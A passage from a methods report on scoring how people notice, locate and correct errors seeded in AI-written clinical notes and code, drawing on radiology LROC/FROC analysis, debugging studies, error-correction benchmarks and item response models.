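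The equivalent for text is to accept the sentences or lines on either side of the error, which would be fair to a programmer who points to the line where a bug takes effect instead of the line above that causes it. But tolerance makes a lucky guess more likely to count as correct. If the neighbouring sentences count, three sentences in ten are usually right, and correcting a raw score of 55 percent for guessing gives (0.55 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.36 instead of 0.50. Researchers should fix the tolerance before they see any answers, so that they can't choose the one that favours the result they expect.

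### Errors without a single place

If an AI system leaves the folic acid out of Mrs K.'s note, a reviewer has nothing to underline. Kasner and colleagues acknowledge that marking spans doesn't suit omissions. One solution is to put a "something is missing" button beside every note, including those without errors, and ask anyone who presses it what is missing. Another is to accept a mark anywhere the missing words could sensibly go, but that makes the correct area large and hard to define.

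A contradiction involves two sentences. Suppose one sentence in a note says that Mrs K. takes methotrexate weekly and another says that she takes it daily. A reviewer with the prescription can tell which sentence is false, but a reviewer with only the note can't, so it would be unfair to mark the second reviewer wrong for choosing the true one. If researchers accept either sentence, the chance of a lucky hit in a ten-sentence note doubles to 20 percent, and a raw score of 55 percent becomes 0.44 after correction for guessing. If they require both, a random guess has only a 1 in 45 chance of being right, but a reviewer who finds one of the two gets no credit.

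Software has a similar problem, since a fault may arise in one place and need repair in another. Chattopadhyay, Ugherughe, Zeller and others built DBGBench, a dataset of 27 real errors in open-source C programs, from hundreds of debugging sessions by professional engineers. It records the fault locations, diagnosis and patch separately. The engineers' explanations typically covered several functions, while their patches tended to stay within one. When researchers seed an error, the natural location is the text they changed.

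### Scoring location together with detection

The ROC curve ignores location, as Chakraborty (2013) notes in *A brief history of FROC paradigm data analysis*. A radiologist who misses a tumour in the left lung but flags a harmless shadow in the right one is still credited with a hit. The localization ROC (LROC) does not count this as a hit. *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, a 1970s study from Johns Hopkins, describes and tests a way to predict the LROC from an ordinary ROC curve.

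Each reader rates every image and marks the most suspicious place. For each rating cutoff, the researchers then calculate two shares:

Horizontal axis = clean images rated at or above the cutoff / all clean images

Vertical axis = faulty images rated at or above the cutoff with the right place marked / all faulty images

An ordinary ROC curve always ends in the top right corner, because at the loosest cutoff the reader says "yes" to everything. An LROC curve ends lower, at the share of faulty images on which the reader marked the right place. Someone who guesses both the rating and the place among ten sentences would have an area of 0.05 under the LROC curve, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary ROC curve.

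Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, scored the same readings both ways. To compare three methods of turning a scanner's raw data into an image, they printed nine models of a human neck, eight with a faint lesion 1 cm wide and one without. Thirteen radiologists each read 936 scans of these models, rated their confidence that there was a lesion, and drew a circle around any they saw. A circle counted if its Dice coefficient with the lesion was at least 0.5. The Dice coefficient is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of their sizes, and for a single span of text it equals F1. Under this rule, the centres of two circles 1 cm wide can be up to about 4 mm apart.

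With the best method, the area was 0.724 under the ROC curve and 0.407 under the LROC curve. A gap of about this size would appear even if radiologists never sensed a lesion they couldn't place, so it doesn't show that they often did, as Ben may have with Mrs K.'s note.

The reason lies in a model set out in *Measuring detection and localization performance*. It assumes that a reader rates an image by its most suspicious spot and marks that spot, and that a lesion doesn't change how suspicious everything else looks. Take a faulty image and a clean one, and compare the lesion, the most suspicious harmless spot in the faulty image, and the most suspicious spot in the clean image. The LROC area, L, is the chance that the lesion is the most suspicious of the three. If it isn't, the two harmless spots are equally likely to be. The reader rates the clean image higher only when its spot comes top,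 which happens with probability (1 − L) / 2. The ordinary ROC area should therefore be:

1 − (1 − L) / 2 = (1 + L) / 2

| Image method (Bellmann and colleagues) | LROC area | ROC area predicted from it | ROC area observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 0.407 | 0.704 | 0.724 |
| Iterative | 0.338 | 0.669 | 0.696 |
| Filtered back projection | 0.313 | 0.657 | 0.671 |

The radiologists detected lesions slightly better than the model predicts, by 0.014 to 0.027, or about one standard error. Some of that excess could come from radiologists who sensed a lesion without locating it, but it could also come from radiologists who found the lesion and drew their circle a little too far from it.

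The LROC score also separated the methods more clearly, with a p-value of 0.002 for the difference between deep learning and iterative images, compared with 0.037 for detection alone. But localization scores varied more between readers. The six more experienced radiologists had an LROC area of 0.394 and the seven trainees 0.318, a difference that was far from significant. A deskilling study with a dozen people per group could easily miss a loss of that size.

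A simpler option is to report two rates. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026), 35 readers examined the same 30 mammogram cases, ten of them with cancer. "Case sensitivity" was the share of cancer cases that a reader rated positive, and "location sensitivity" was the share in which the reader also placed the mark within the radius of the lesion.

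### Several errors in one text

The LROC allows for only one error per image, and AI output often contains more. The free-response ROC, or FROC, lets people mark and rate as many places as they like. Its axes are:

Vertical axis = errors correctly located / all errors

Horizontal axis = marks in wrong places / all items

If 20 notes contain 30 seeded errors and a reviewer makes 24 marks, 18 of them right, she has located 60 percent of the errors with 0.3 false marks per note. This is one point on the curve, and counting only the marks above a given confidence cutoff gives another. The horizontal axis, false marks per note, has no upper limit because a reviewer can make any number of marks. An alternative version instead uses the share of clean items with at least one false mark above the cutoff, which can't exceed 1.

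Plain FROC also lets a text with many errors dominate the score. If one note has three errors and two others have one each, a reviewer who finds only the three in the first note has located 60 percent of the errors. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* used weights that add up to 1 for each patient, so that every patient counts equally. If the errors within each note were weighted equally in this way, the reviewer would score 33 percent, for one note out of three.

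### Locating bugs and fixing them

Studies of students debugging programs give good evidence that locating errors is a separate skill. Participants know from the start that the program is faulty, so noticing plays little part.

Katz and Anderson (1987) ran four experiments with students who knew the programming language LISP reasonably well. The students' own bugs were mostly slips, which they were unlikely to repeat. They had difficulty finding the faulty line, but could usually fix the bug once they had found it. They used several search methods, and their choice depended on whether they were debugging their own program or someone else's. The method affected which lines they looked at, but once they had settled on a line, it made little difference to how well they judged whether the line was correct or how well they fixed it.

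Fitzgerald and colleagues (2008), in *Debugging: finding, fixing and flailing*, repeated the study in modified form with 21 students at seven colleges and universities. The students were taking their second programming course and worked in Java. Each first wrote a program for a typical introductory problem, then debugged a version that ran but contained logic errors. They found 70 percent of the bugs and fixed 97 percent of those they found. They had the most trouble with arithmetic errors and wrong loop conditions. Most good debuggers were also good programmers, but some good programmers were poor debuggers, which suggests that finding a bug takes more than the knowledge needed to write the code. Students in *Debugging From the Student Perspective* also reported that finding bugs was harder than fixing them.

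The 97 percent figure overstates how well the students could fix bugs, since it leaves out the bugs they never found, which were probably harder to fix as well. The students had also just solved the same problem themselves, so they knew what the code should do. And these were beginners' bugs, which are often easy to fix once found. By contrast, an accountant who spots an implausible figure in an AI summary may not know the correct one.

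Finding a bug also takes more than understanding what has gone wrong. In a set of paper exercises, students saw the symptoms of a bug and had to suggest its cause. Most could work out the likely problem from a single failed test, but far fewer could locate it in the code or supply a fix.

### The right place for the wrong reason

*Debugging*, a companion paper by Zander, Simon and colleagues on the same 21 students, reports that some found errors by noticing code that "just didn't look right". These students had the right location but no reason for it, so a scorer who required a reason would have failed them.

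Other researchers also score the reason for marking a location. *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography* counted a lesion as located only if the radiologist marked the correct quarter of the breast and described the right type of finding. Kasner and colleagues calculate a "soft" F1 that ignores the type of error and a "hard" F1 that gives credit only if the type matches.

The stricter rule makes sense when the marked area is large, because a quarter of a breast can contain both a tumour and something harmless. The sentence with Mrs K.'s two doses poses the same problem. A reviewer who underlines it and writes "folic acid should be daily" has objected to the sound dose and missed the dangerous one, so she shouldn't get the point. If she marks "once a day" and writes that daily methotrexate damages the eyes, she should get the point, because she has found the error even though her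 reason is medically wrong. She should lose the point for her reason only when it shows that she meant something else in the same place.

Researchers can apply this rule by asking reviewers for their reason after they have chosen a location, and scoring it separately. Asking for reasons may change how people read, as it seems to have done in Baker and Anderson's follow-up, so a test that asks for them should require them from every group, both at baseline and at the end.

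## Scoring correction

After a reviewer changes a text, the researcher must decide whether the new version is right. The researcher can check Mrs K.'s dose against the prescription, but a muddled paragraph or faulty program usually has several good repairs, and the reviewer's may differ greatly from the one the researcher expected. Researchers can run a repaired program, ask experts to judge the correction, or compare it with a reference text. Each method accepts some wrong corrections or rejects some right ones.

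### Running the corrected version

By running the corrected code, a researcher can give credit for any repair that works, however the participant wrote it. Suppose a clinic's program should list every patient whose last blood test was 90 or more days ago, but an AI system wrote the condition as "more than 90 days", which leaves out patients on day 90. The researcher runs each participant's correction on three patients, at 30, 90 and 120 days, and the program should list the last two. One participant writes "90 days or more" and another writes "more than 89 days". Both pass, and both are correct because the program counts whole days.

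A third participant writes "60 days or more" and also passes, although the program now lists some patients a month early. He may have lowered the number until day 90 appeared. He would have failed a test at 89 days, so researchers need test cases on both sides of the seeded error. They also need to hide the tests, because a participant who can see them could write code that handles only those cases. Rerunning the tests the program passed before the change will reveal some of what a correction has broken.

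Tests can also reject good work. If a test requires the word "Overdue" beside a patient's name, a participant who changes it to "Test due" will fail, even if she correctly repaired the condition in the code. Researchers can extend the method to spreadsheets and calculations, but not to documents such as clinic letters, which can't be run.

### Rating by experts

Experts can recognise a good correction in any wording, but they need rules, or each will grade by personal taste. Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, used three questions in a fixed order. They had built AI systems that rewrite claims to agree with evidence from Wikipedia, and they asked four people from their laboratory, none of them co-authors, to rate the results:

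1. Is the sentence intelligible without further context?
2. Does the evidence support it?
3. Does it correct the error? The rater could answer that the claim now agreed better with the evidence, that the system had ignored the claim and added unrelated information, or that the claim had needed no correction.

A "no" on one question automatically counted as "no" on the later ones, because an unintelligible sentence can't state a supported fact or correct anything. Scores therefore can't rise from one question to the next. For the best system, the raters judged 98.9 percent of sentences intelligible, 88.9 percent supported and 68.9 percent corrected.

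The third question is needed because a true sentence may not correct the error. A system could replace "France is in South America" with "France is a republic", which the evidence supports, but the error was about where France is, so the corrected claim should place it in Europe. A reviewer who deletes the methotrexate from Mrs K.'s note would also pass the first two questions, because everything left in the sentence is true, but would fail the third. Dev's "twice a week" fails the second question.

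When people are being tested, the automatic "no" can understate what they know. A nurse who writes "methotrexate 15 mg week one time" might fail on intelligibility and lose credit for getting the dose right. Researchers studying clinical skill should rate the wording separately so that they don't mistake weak grammar for a lack of pharmacological knowledge.

Two raters judged a fifth of the sentences so that Thorne and Vlachos could calculate Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.92 for the first two questions and 0.86 for the third. Some of the agreement on the later questions was automatic, because two raters who both found a sentence unintelligible could not then disagree about it. The raters were also judging short claims with the evidence in front of them, so experts judging a corrected legal argument would probably agree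 less often.

Those raters did not know which system had written a sentence. Raters in a deskilling study also shouldn't know whether an answer comes from the baseline or the final test, or whether the person who wrote it had been using AI. An expert who expects AI users to have lost skill may grade their borderline answers more harshly.

### Comparing with a reference text

A computer can score thousands of corrections by counting the words they share with a reference answer, and researchers have used text similarity to score doctors. The simplest score divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in the two texts. The table applies this formula to Mrs K.'s medication sentence, using the original, correct sentence as the reference.

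| Reviewer's sentence | Word overlap | Dose right? |
|---|---|---|
| She takes methotrexate 15 mg once a week and folic acid 5 mg once a week. | 1.00 | yes |
| She takes methotrexate 15 mg once a day and folic acid 5 mg once a week. (unchanged) | 0.94 | no |
| She takes methotrexate 15 mg twice a week and folic acid 5 mg once a week. | 0.94 | no |
| She takes methotrexate 15 mg weekly and folic acid 5 mg once a week. | 0.87 | yes |
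| Her weekly medicines are methotrexate 15 mg and folic acid 5 mg. | 0.57 | yes |

Both answers with the wrong dose score higher than two of the answers with the right one. The reviewer who did nothing gets 0.94 because the error was a single word, while the reviewer who wrote "weekly" loses points for using a synonym. The last reviewer gave a valid alternative and gets the lowest score.

Better measures take the uncorrected text into account. SARI, developed for judging simplified sentences, compares the original, the new version and the reference. It scores the words the writer added, kept and deleted, and averages the three results, so a version that leaves an error in place scores much lower. Thorne and Vlachos found that SARI scores correlated at 0.91 with their raters' judgments of whether a system had corrected the claim. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, did equally well,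 but BLEU-1, which measures how many of the new version's words also occur in the reference, had a correlation of only 0.05. Thorne and Vlachos had one reference per claim, and pointed out that valid corrections can differ from it. Even a correlation of 0.91 is a poor reason to trust the score of a single answer, because a measure can rank systems correctly on average while misjudging many individual sentences.

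Another method compares only the changes. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems proofread Chinese professional writing. It recorded each seeded error as a stretch of text and its replacement, and credited a correction only if the system changed the same place in the same way. This rule would mark both wrong doses in the table as wrong, but also both right answers that use different words. Kai and colleagues accept that a single reference can't cover every valid correction and that their scores are probably too low as a result.

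The reference answer can be wrong. Kai and colleagues found an example in an older set of spelling exercises, where the original sentence described the US Constitution as a flexible "line law". The official answer changed "line law" to "constitution", which fixed the misspelling but left a false claim, since scholars commonly regard the US Constitution as rigid. A reviewer who also corrected "flexible" to "rigid" would have lost marks.

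Similarity works best as a first filter. A corrected note can pass automatically if the whole note matches the reference word for word, or differs only in using an answer the researchers approved beforehand. An expert should read the other notes.

### A graded scale

Carla, who left the wrong dose unchanged, and Dev, who replaced it with another wrong one, get the same score if researchers mark corrections only as right or wrong. They can record the difference by sorting each correction into one of five grades.

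| Grade | Example from Mrs K.'s note |
|---|---|
| No change | The sentence still says 15 mg once a day |
| Changed but still wrong | Methotrexate 15 mg twice a week |
| Partly right | "Methotrexate once a week", with the 15 mg left out |
| Right | Methotrexate 15 mg once a week |
| Right, but with a new error elsewhere | Methotrexate 15 mg once a week, and folic acid 50 mg |

"Partly right" needs the most careful definition. Kai and colleagues, who checked more than 16,000 suggestions from commercial proofreading software, called a suggestion "partially valid" if it marked a real problem but offered an inappropriate or incomplete repair. That definition would include Dev's repair. A stricter, safer rule for clinical notes is that a partly right answer must remove the error and add nothing false. Under that rule, deleting the methotrexate would be partly right.

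A reviewer may fix a surface mistake, such as a misspelling, and miss a more serious error in the same words. In a medical example from *CLFEC*, a note gave a misspelt diagnosis of urethritis, but the symptoms it described pointed to vaginitis. The AI systems often corrected the spelling and left the wrong diagnosis. A reviewer who does the same should be scored "changed but still wrong" if the seeded error was the diagnosis. If the researchers seeded both errors, they should grade each separately.

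It is clearer to report how many answers fall in each grade than to score the grades 0 to 4 and average them. Those scores would rate Dev's new wrong dose above no change, although it may be more dangerous. Counts for each grade also help explain why the nurses' corrections fell from 14 to 11. If the three lost corrections moved to "no change", the nurses may have overlooked the errors or not known what to write. If they moved to "changed but still wrong", the nurses still knew that something needed changing but supplied the wrong answer.

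Only the grade "right" meets the definition of correction. A study should still report the last grade separately, because a nurse who corrected the methotrexate dose and then mistyped the folic acid has shown that she knows what the methotrexate dose should be. To assign that grade, the scorer has to compare the note with the draft and check every change, including those far from the seeded error.

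### Overcorrection

Overcorrection means changing something that was right. Clean items measure it best, because every change to them is unnecessary. Overcorrection differs from a false alarm, because a reviewer may report a correct sentence, check it against the prescription and leave it unchanged, or may change a correct sentence without reporting it as wrong.

Kai and colleagues measured overcorrection as the number of edits per 100 characters of text. They knew how many edits each kind of text needed, and error-free paragraphs needed none. The AI systems' edit rates on those paragraphs ranged from 0.15 to 1.15. The table compares the systems at the two extremes, GLM-4.7 set up to list its planned checks before editing and DeepSeek-V3.2 set up to correct language first and facts afterwards.

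| Text (Kai and colleagues) | Edits needed per 100 characters | GLM-4.7 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and factual errors | 0.72 | 0.55 | 1.29 |
| Language errors only | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.53 |
| Factual errors only | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.54 |
| No errors | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 |

In an error-free paragraph of average length for the dataset (466 characters), GLM-4.7 would make fewer than one unnecessary edit and DeepSeek-V3.2 more than five. DeepSeek-V3.2 also edited error-free text almost as heavily as text with errors. A researcher who had only the paragraphs with errors might have mistaken its many edits for thoroughness.

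The same calculation works for people, using edits per 100 words, but it needs two adjustments. First, scorers should count changes that alter the meaning separately from other changes. Many of the systems' unnecessary changes were matters of taste, justified as "more formal" or "more standard". A reviewer who changes "her pain has eased" to "her pain has improved" has done no harm, while one who changes folic acid from weekly to daily has introduced an error.

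The other problem arises when people rewrite sentences, because software that compares two versions of a text may count a rewritten sentence as one edit or as eight, depending on its settings. Reporting the share of clean notes in which a person changed the meaning at least once avoids this problem, and readers can understand that share without knowing how the software counts edits.

Overcorrection also distorts precision, the share of a person's changes that were needed. Suppose a reviewer corrects every error but also makes one unnecessary change in every second note. If each note contains two errors, 80 percent of her changes are needed. If there is only one error in every ten notes, the figure falls to 17 percent, though she is working the same way. Kai and colleagues found that their systems' precision also fell as the text became cleaner. A deskilling study that reports precision should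 therefore seed errors at the same density in its baseline and final tests.

### Corrections without noticing

A reviewer can correct an error without noticing it by rewriting the whole note, or by asking the AI system for another draft that happens to have the right dose. The reviewer might also have rewritten or regenerated a note that had no errors.

People can also correct an error without reporting it when they change only the faulty part. The evidence comes from fast tasks in which people make slips of their own. Rabbitt (1966) had people respond continuously to signals, each with its own response, in one task with four choices and two with ten. Their corrections were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses. In a separate four-choice experiment, people could correct their errors accurately without being told they had made one. People were also faster and more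 accurate when they made the response they should have made than when they used one common response to signal any error.

These people found it easier to correct an error than to report it. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, cite a later experiment in which corrections took 179 milliseconds on average, compared with 382 for ordinary correct responses. They conclude that the brain must detect the error before the correction starts, perhaps even before the wrong response is complete. This kind of detection is weaker than noticing, which requires the person to judge that there is an error.

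Some psychologists think that people correct an error internally before they detect it. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* explains that, in this theory, people keep processing a signal after they respond, arrive at the right response, and detect the error because the two responses differ. *Metacognition in human decision-making* reports supporting evidence that people are worse at detecting their own errors when the signal appears only briefly, which leaves them less to keep processing. A doctor reading Mrs K.'s note might similarly expect "once a week" and notice the error because the note differs.

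Typing is closer to editing. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (Pinet and Nozari, 2022), online volunteers screened for speed and accuracy typed dictated words of seven or eight letters, with 1.8 seconds for each. After each word, they said whether they had made an error, and they were told explicitly that a corrected error still counted. In the first study, with 60 people, typists pressed backspace on 900 of the words they mistyped but reported no error on 173 of these (19 percent).

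The second study, with 85 people, tried to rule out innocent explanations. The typists had to type out "yes" or "no", so that one wrong keypress couldn't change their answer, and the question asked about errors "when you first typed the word". They still reported no error on 394 (10 percent) of the 3,817 words with a backspace. Asked next whether they had tried to correct anything, they said no in 61 percent of those cases. Pinet and Nozari also tested whether the typists had forgotten their corrections. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, so forgetting should have made unreported corrections most common in the middle of words, but it did not.

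Some of the denials may still be careless answers. In the same study, typists claimed they had tried to correct 825 words for which they had never pressed backspace, so their reports were unreliable in both directions. The test for forgetting also assumes that people remember their corrections the way they remember items in a list. But careless answers would not explain why people answered "no" twice so often, and Pinet and Nozari needed only to show that unconscious correction sometimes happens.

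Logan and Crump (2010) showed how much such reports depend on the final text. While skilled typists worked, the computer sometimes inserted errors they had not made and corrected errors they had. When asked, the typists took the blame for the inserted errors and credit for the corrected words. But their typing slowed after their own errors, even when the screen showed the right word, and did not slow after the inserted ones. People who have just repaired an AI draft may likewise look at the corrected version and say that there was no error.

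Typists, unlike reviewers, know what the text was meant to say, and a typing slip is easier to correct without noticing than a wrong dose. These experiments therefore don't show how often reviewers correct errors in AI output without noticing them, but they are good reason not to assume that everyone who corrected an error would also have reported it.

### Recording these cases

A scorer should record the three outcomes separately and never fill in one from another. If Eve changes the daily dose to a weekly one and then answers that the draft contained no error, her record should read "noticing: no, correction: right". If the test never asks whether the draft contained an error, her targeted change is reasonable evidence that she noticed one, but the scorer should mark the noticing as inferred. If scorers fill in noticing from correction, the study cannot find anyone who corrected an error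 without noticing it.

Some psychologists give people a button to press whenever they notice an error. According to *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, this can bias people towards not signalling, especially when the next task follows quickly. The results in *The influence of error detection and error significance* also suggest that people sometimes correct an error instead of signalling it. A correct response followed 43.6 percent of the errors that people did not signal, but only 9.5 percent of those that they did. Asking for a "yes" or "no" on every note avoids the button's bias. The question should be "Did the draft you were given contain an error?", so that nobody answers about the corrected version.

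When a reviewer replaces a whole passage, the scorer should grade the new text as usual but label it a rewrite, and give no credit for localization unless the reviewer also pointed to the error. Comparing how often she rewrites faulty and error-free notes helps show whether she is responding to errors. If she rewrites 30 of 50 faulty notes and 4 of 50 error-free ones, she probably is, even if she never says what was wrong. If she rewrites 30 faulty notes and 29 error-free ones, she is not, however good the final text is.

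Corrections that come from the AI system need a separate label, because they show what the person and the tool can do together. An unaided test excludes them. In a test with the tool available, researchers should save every draft and request, because different requests could produce the same final note. "The methotrexate dose is wrong, please fix it" shows that the reviewer noticed and located the error, while "try again" shows neither. If the question is only whether the reviewer knows the right dose, researchers can avoid most of this ambiguity with a location-given item, which shows her the error and asks for the correction.

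## Combining the three scores

People usually have to notice an error before they can locate it, and locate it before they can correct it. A reviewer who signs off Mrs K.'s note as correct has no reason to point to a sentence or change the dose, even if the reviewer knows the right one. The missing correction therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer could have corrected the dose. Researchers who want a correction score have to decide how to treat errors that a reviewer didn't notice or locate.

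### Joint and conditional scores

The chance that a person gets through all three steps on a seeded error is a product:

P(noticed, located and corrected) = P(N) × P(L | N) × P(C | N, L)

P(N) is the chance that she notices the error. P(L | N) is the chance that she locates it if she has noticed it, and P(C | N, L) is the chance that she corrects it if she has noticed and located it.

Suppose a reviewer checks notes that contain 100 seeded errors. She notices 80, locates 60 of those, and corrects 45 of those 60. Her joint scores, which are shares of all 100 errors, are 80, 60 and 45 percent. Her conditional scores, which are shares of the errors she got right at the previous step, are 75 percent for both localization (60 of 80) and correction (45 of 60). Multiplying 0.80 by 0.75 and 0.75 gives her joint correction score of 0.45.

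The joint score matters to patients because she left 55 of the 100 errors uncorrected. The conditional score appeals to anyone studying skill loss because it looks like a measure of skill at a single step. The two scores can differ widely. The students fixed 97 percent of the Java bugs they found, but they found only 70 percent of the bugs, so their joint score was 68 percent.

The joint score excludes errors that a reviewer corrects without noticing them. If the reviewer also rewrote some passages she thought were sound and happened to remove three more errors, 48 of the 100 errors would be gone, but her joint score would still be 45 percent. A study should report those three separately. Adding them to the 45 would give her a conditional correction score of 80 percent (48 of 60), although the three were not among the 60 errors she had located.

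### Zero after a failed step

Some scoring rules give zero for every step after a failed one. Thorne and Vlachos, for example, automatically counted an unintelligible sentence as unsupported and uncorrected. A contest for AI systems shows how much this choice can matter. *Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task on Medical Error Detection and Correction* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes how seventeen teams built systems to check clinical notes. Each note was either correct or contained one deliberately inserted error. A system had to output whether there was an error, the number of the faulty sentence, and a corrected version of that sentence.

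The organisers scored each rewritten sentence on its similarity to a reference answer, using the average of three automatic measures, and then combined these scores in two ways. The conditional score averages them over only the notes where both the reference and the system had a correction. The composite score covers every note. A system gets 1 point for passing a note with no error, 0 for missing an error or flagging a correct note, and the similarity score for flagging a note that does contain an error.

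| Team | Notes rightly passed or flagged | Conditional score | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMind | 0.622 | 0.787 | 0.574 |
| HSE NLP | 0.522 | 0.781 | 0.512 |
| MediFact | 0.737 | 0.446 | 0.535 |

HSE NLP came third of fifteen on the conditional score and eleventh on the composite. MediFact rose from fourteenth to eighth.

The number of errors behind each team's conditional score can also be calculated from these figures. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), which describes the dataset, reports that 475 of the 925 notes in the test set contained an error. A rightly flagged error earns a full point in the first column but only its similarity score in the composite. For HSE NLP, the gap between the two columns is 0.0105, or 9.7 points over 925 notes. Each rightly flagged error lost 0.219 points on average (1 − 0.781), so the team rightly flagged about 44 errors.

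HSE NLP's high correction score is therefore based on about 9 percent of the errors, assuming that the team's system rewrote a sentence in exactly the notes it flagged. The same calculation gives about 207 errors for PromptMind and 337 for MediFact. The systems were graded on different sets of notes, and a system that flags so few errors has probably picked the most obvious ones.

The composite score has a different fault. It gives a full point for each of the 450 sound notes left unflagged, so a system that passed every note without reading it would score 0.486. The organisers' own baseline, built on GPT-4, scored 0.473. It correctly flagged about 400 errors but also flagged more than 240 sound notes. A nurse who approved every note could therefore outscore a colleague who checked carefully but flagged too many sound ones.

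A better summary is a joint score over only the faulty notes, with false alarms reported separately. If unflagged errors count as zero, HSE NLP would score about 0.07 on the faulty notes, MediFact 0.32 and PromptMind 0.34.

Giving a missed error zero for the later steps is correct for a joint score, but researchers can't then use the correction score to measure how well people correct errors. If a group of nurses notices 11 errors instead of 14 but still fixes every error it notices, its correction score falls by the same amount as its noticing score, because the same three misses lower both.

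### The trap in conditional scores

Leaving out the errors a person never noticed seems to solve this problem, since her score then depends only on errors she had a chance to fix. But it creates another problem when the set of errors she notices changes.

Suppose a test has 100 seeded errors, 50 easy and 50 hard. A reviewer fixes 90 percent of the easy errors she notices and 50 percent of the hard ones. For simplicity, assume she locates every error she notices. Before she starts using AI, she notices all the easy errors and 40 of the hard ones. Afterwards, she still notices all the easy errors but only 10 of the hard ones.

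| | Easy errors noticed | Hard errors noticed | Errors fixed | Conditional score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI use | 50 | 40 | 45 + 20 = 65 | 65 of 90 = 72% | 65% |
| After AI use | 50 | 10 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 50 of 60 = 83% | 50% |

Her ability to fix errors hasn't changed, yet her conditional score has risen by 11 percentage points. She now overlooks most of the hard errors, so they no longer lower her average. A researcher with only this score might conclude that working with AI had taught her to correct mistakes.

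The same effect can hide a real loss. Suppose that she also becomes worse at fixing both kinds of error, and now fixes 86 percent of the easy ones (43 of 50) and 30 percent of the hard ones (3 of 10). Her conditional score is 46 of 60, or 77 percent, which is still higher than the 72 percent she started with.

Greater caution alone could raise a reviewer's conditional correction score, even if she recognises errors about as well as before. If her response criterion rose while her d′ barely changed, she would stop reporting the errors she was least sure of. People are often unsure about an error because they don't know what the right version would be, so the errors she stopped reporting would often be ones she couldn't have corrected.

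The joint score moves in the right direction here, since more errors now reach the patient. But as with the nurses, you can't tell from it which skill she lost.

### Adjusting for difficulty

If researchers know which errors are easy and which are hard, they can calculate a correction rate for each group and give the groups equal weight. In the first version of the example, this correctly gives (90 + 50) / 2 = 70 percent both before and after AI use. In the version with a real loss, it gives 70 percent before and 58 percent after.

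The second test gives little information about the hard errors. The reviewer noticed only ten of them, and a rate of 50 percent based on ten attempts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Researchers can pool attempts from many reviewers, but they will still have the fewest for the errors that people miss most often.

Researchers need a fair measure of how hard each error is to fix. If they estimate this only from the people who noticed the error, an obscure error may look easy because only the best reviewers tried to fix it. It is safer to use a separate group who are told where the errors are.

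Most tests have a range of difficulty that two groups can't capture. Item response models, which testing companies use to compare people who answered different questions, give each person an ability and each item a difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the person has a 50 percent chance of fixing the error. A reviewer with an ability of 0 would fix an error of difficulty 0 half the time and an error of difficulty −2.2 about 90 percent of the time, like the reviewer in the example. With an ability of −1, she would fix them 27 and 77 percent of the time. The model estimates abilities and difficulties together, so a person who attempted only easy errors gets no extra credit for fixing most of them.

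A sequential item response model applies this formula to each step in turn, giving every error separate difficulties for noticing, locating and correcting. When a person fails a step, the model treats the later steps as missing rather than wrong. The plain sequential model gives each person a single ability for all the steps. A tree-shaped model gives each person a separate ability at each branch, so noticing can decline while correction stays the same. A deskilling study needs the tree-shaped model because a single ability would rule out the difference the study is looking for.

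Both models assume that once we know a person's abilities and an error's difficulties, her noticing the error gives no further information about whether she can fix it. This is doubtful for this kind of work, because the same piece of knowledge often lets a person do both. For example, whether a nurse notices the daily methotrexate dose and can correct it depends on whether she knows that arthritis patients take the drug weekly.

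Suppose a nurse knows the usual doses of 60 drugs out of 100. A test contains one wrong dose for each drug, and nothing else in the notes gives the errors away. She notices and corrects the 60 errors for the drugs she knows. Six months later she has forgotten 15 of the doses, so she notices and corrects only 45 errors. Her conditional correction score is 100 percent both times, and a tree-shaped model would attribute the whole decline to noticing. But if someone had pointed out every error and asked for the right dose, she would have corrected 60 the first time and 45 the second. Reanalysing the errors she noticed can't reveal this decline in correction, because she never tried to correct the others.

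### Bounds and principal strata

Researchers who don't trust these assumptions can instead calculate the best and worst the missing results could have been. In the example with easy and hard errors, the reviewer fixed 65 errors before AI use and didn't notice 10. If someone had pointed out those 10, she might have fixed anywhere from none to all of them, so her correction rate over all 100 errors would have been between 65 and 75 percent. After AI use, she fixed 50 and didn't notice 40, so the range is 50 to 90 percent.

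The true rate was 70 percent both times, and both ranges include it, but they are also consistent with a fall or rise of 25 points. The width of each range is the share of errors she missed, so the method works well when people notice nearly all errors but gives little information when they notice far fewer.

A narrower question may have a more precise answer. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they compare patients' quality of life after two treatments and some patients die before anyone can measure it. If one treatment keeps more very sick patients alive, its survivors may look worse on average. One solution is to compare only the patients who would have survived under either treatment. These patients form a principal stratum, a group defined by what would have happened to its members under both conditions.

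In a deskilling study, the equivalent group is the errors that a reviewer would notice whether or not she had used AI for six months. Nobody can observe this group directly, because each reviewer either used AI for those six months or didn't. Researchers therefore usually assume that AI use never leads anyone to notice an error she would otherwise have missed.

Under this assumption, the 60 errors that the reviewer noticed after AI use are all among the 90 she would have noticed without it. After AI use, she fixed 50 of the 60 (83 percent). Without AI use, she fixed 65 of the 90, but we don't know how many of those were among the 60. If she fixed all 30 of the other errors, she fixed only 35 of the 60 (58 percent). If she fixed only 5 of the others, she fixed all 60 (100 percent). The effect of AI use on her correction rate for these 60 errors is therefore between a loss of 17 percentage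 points and a gain of 25.

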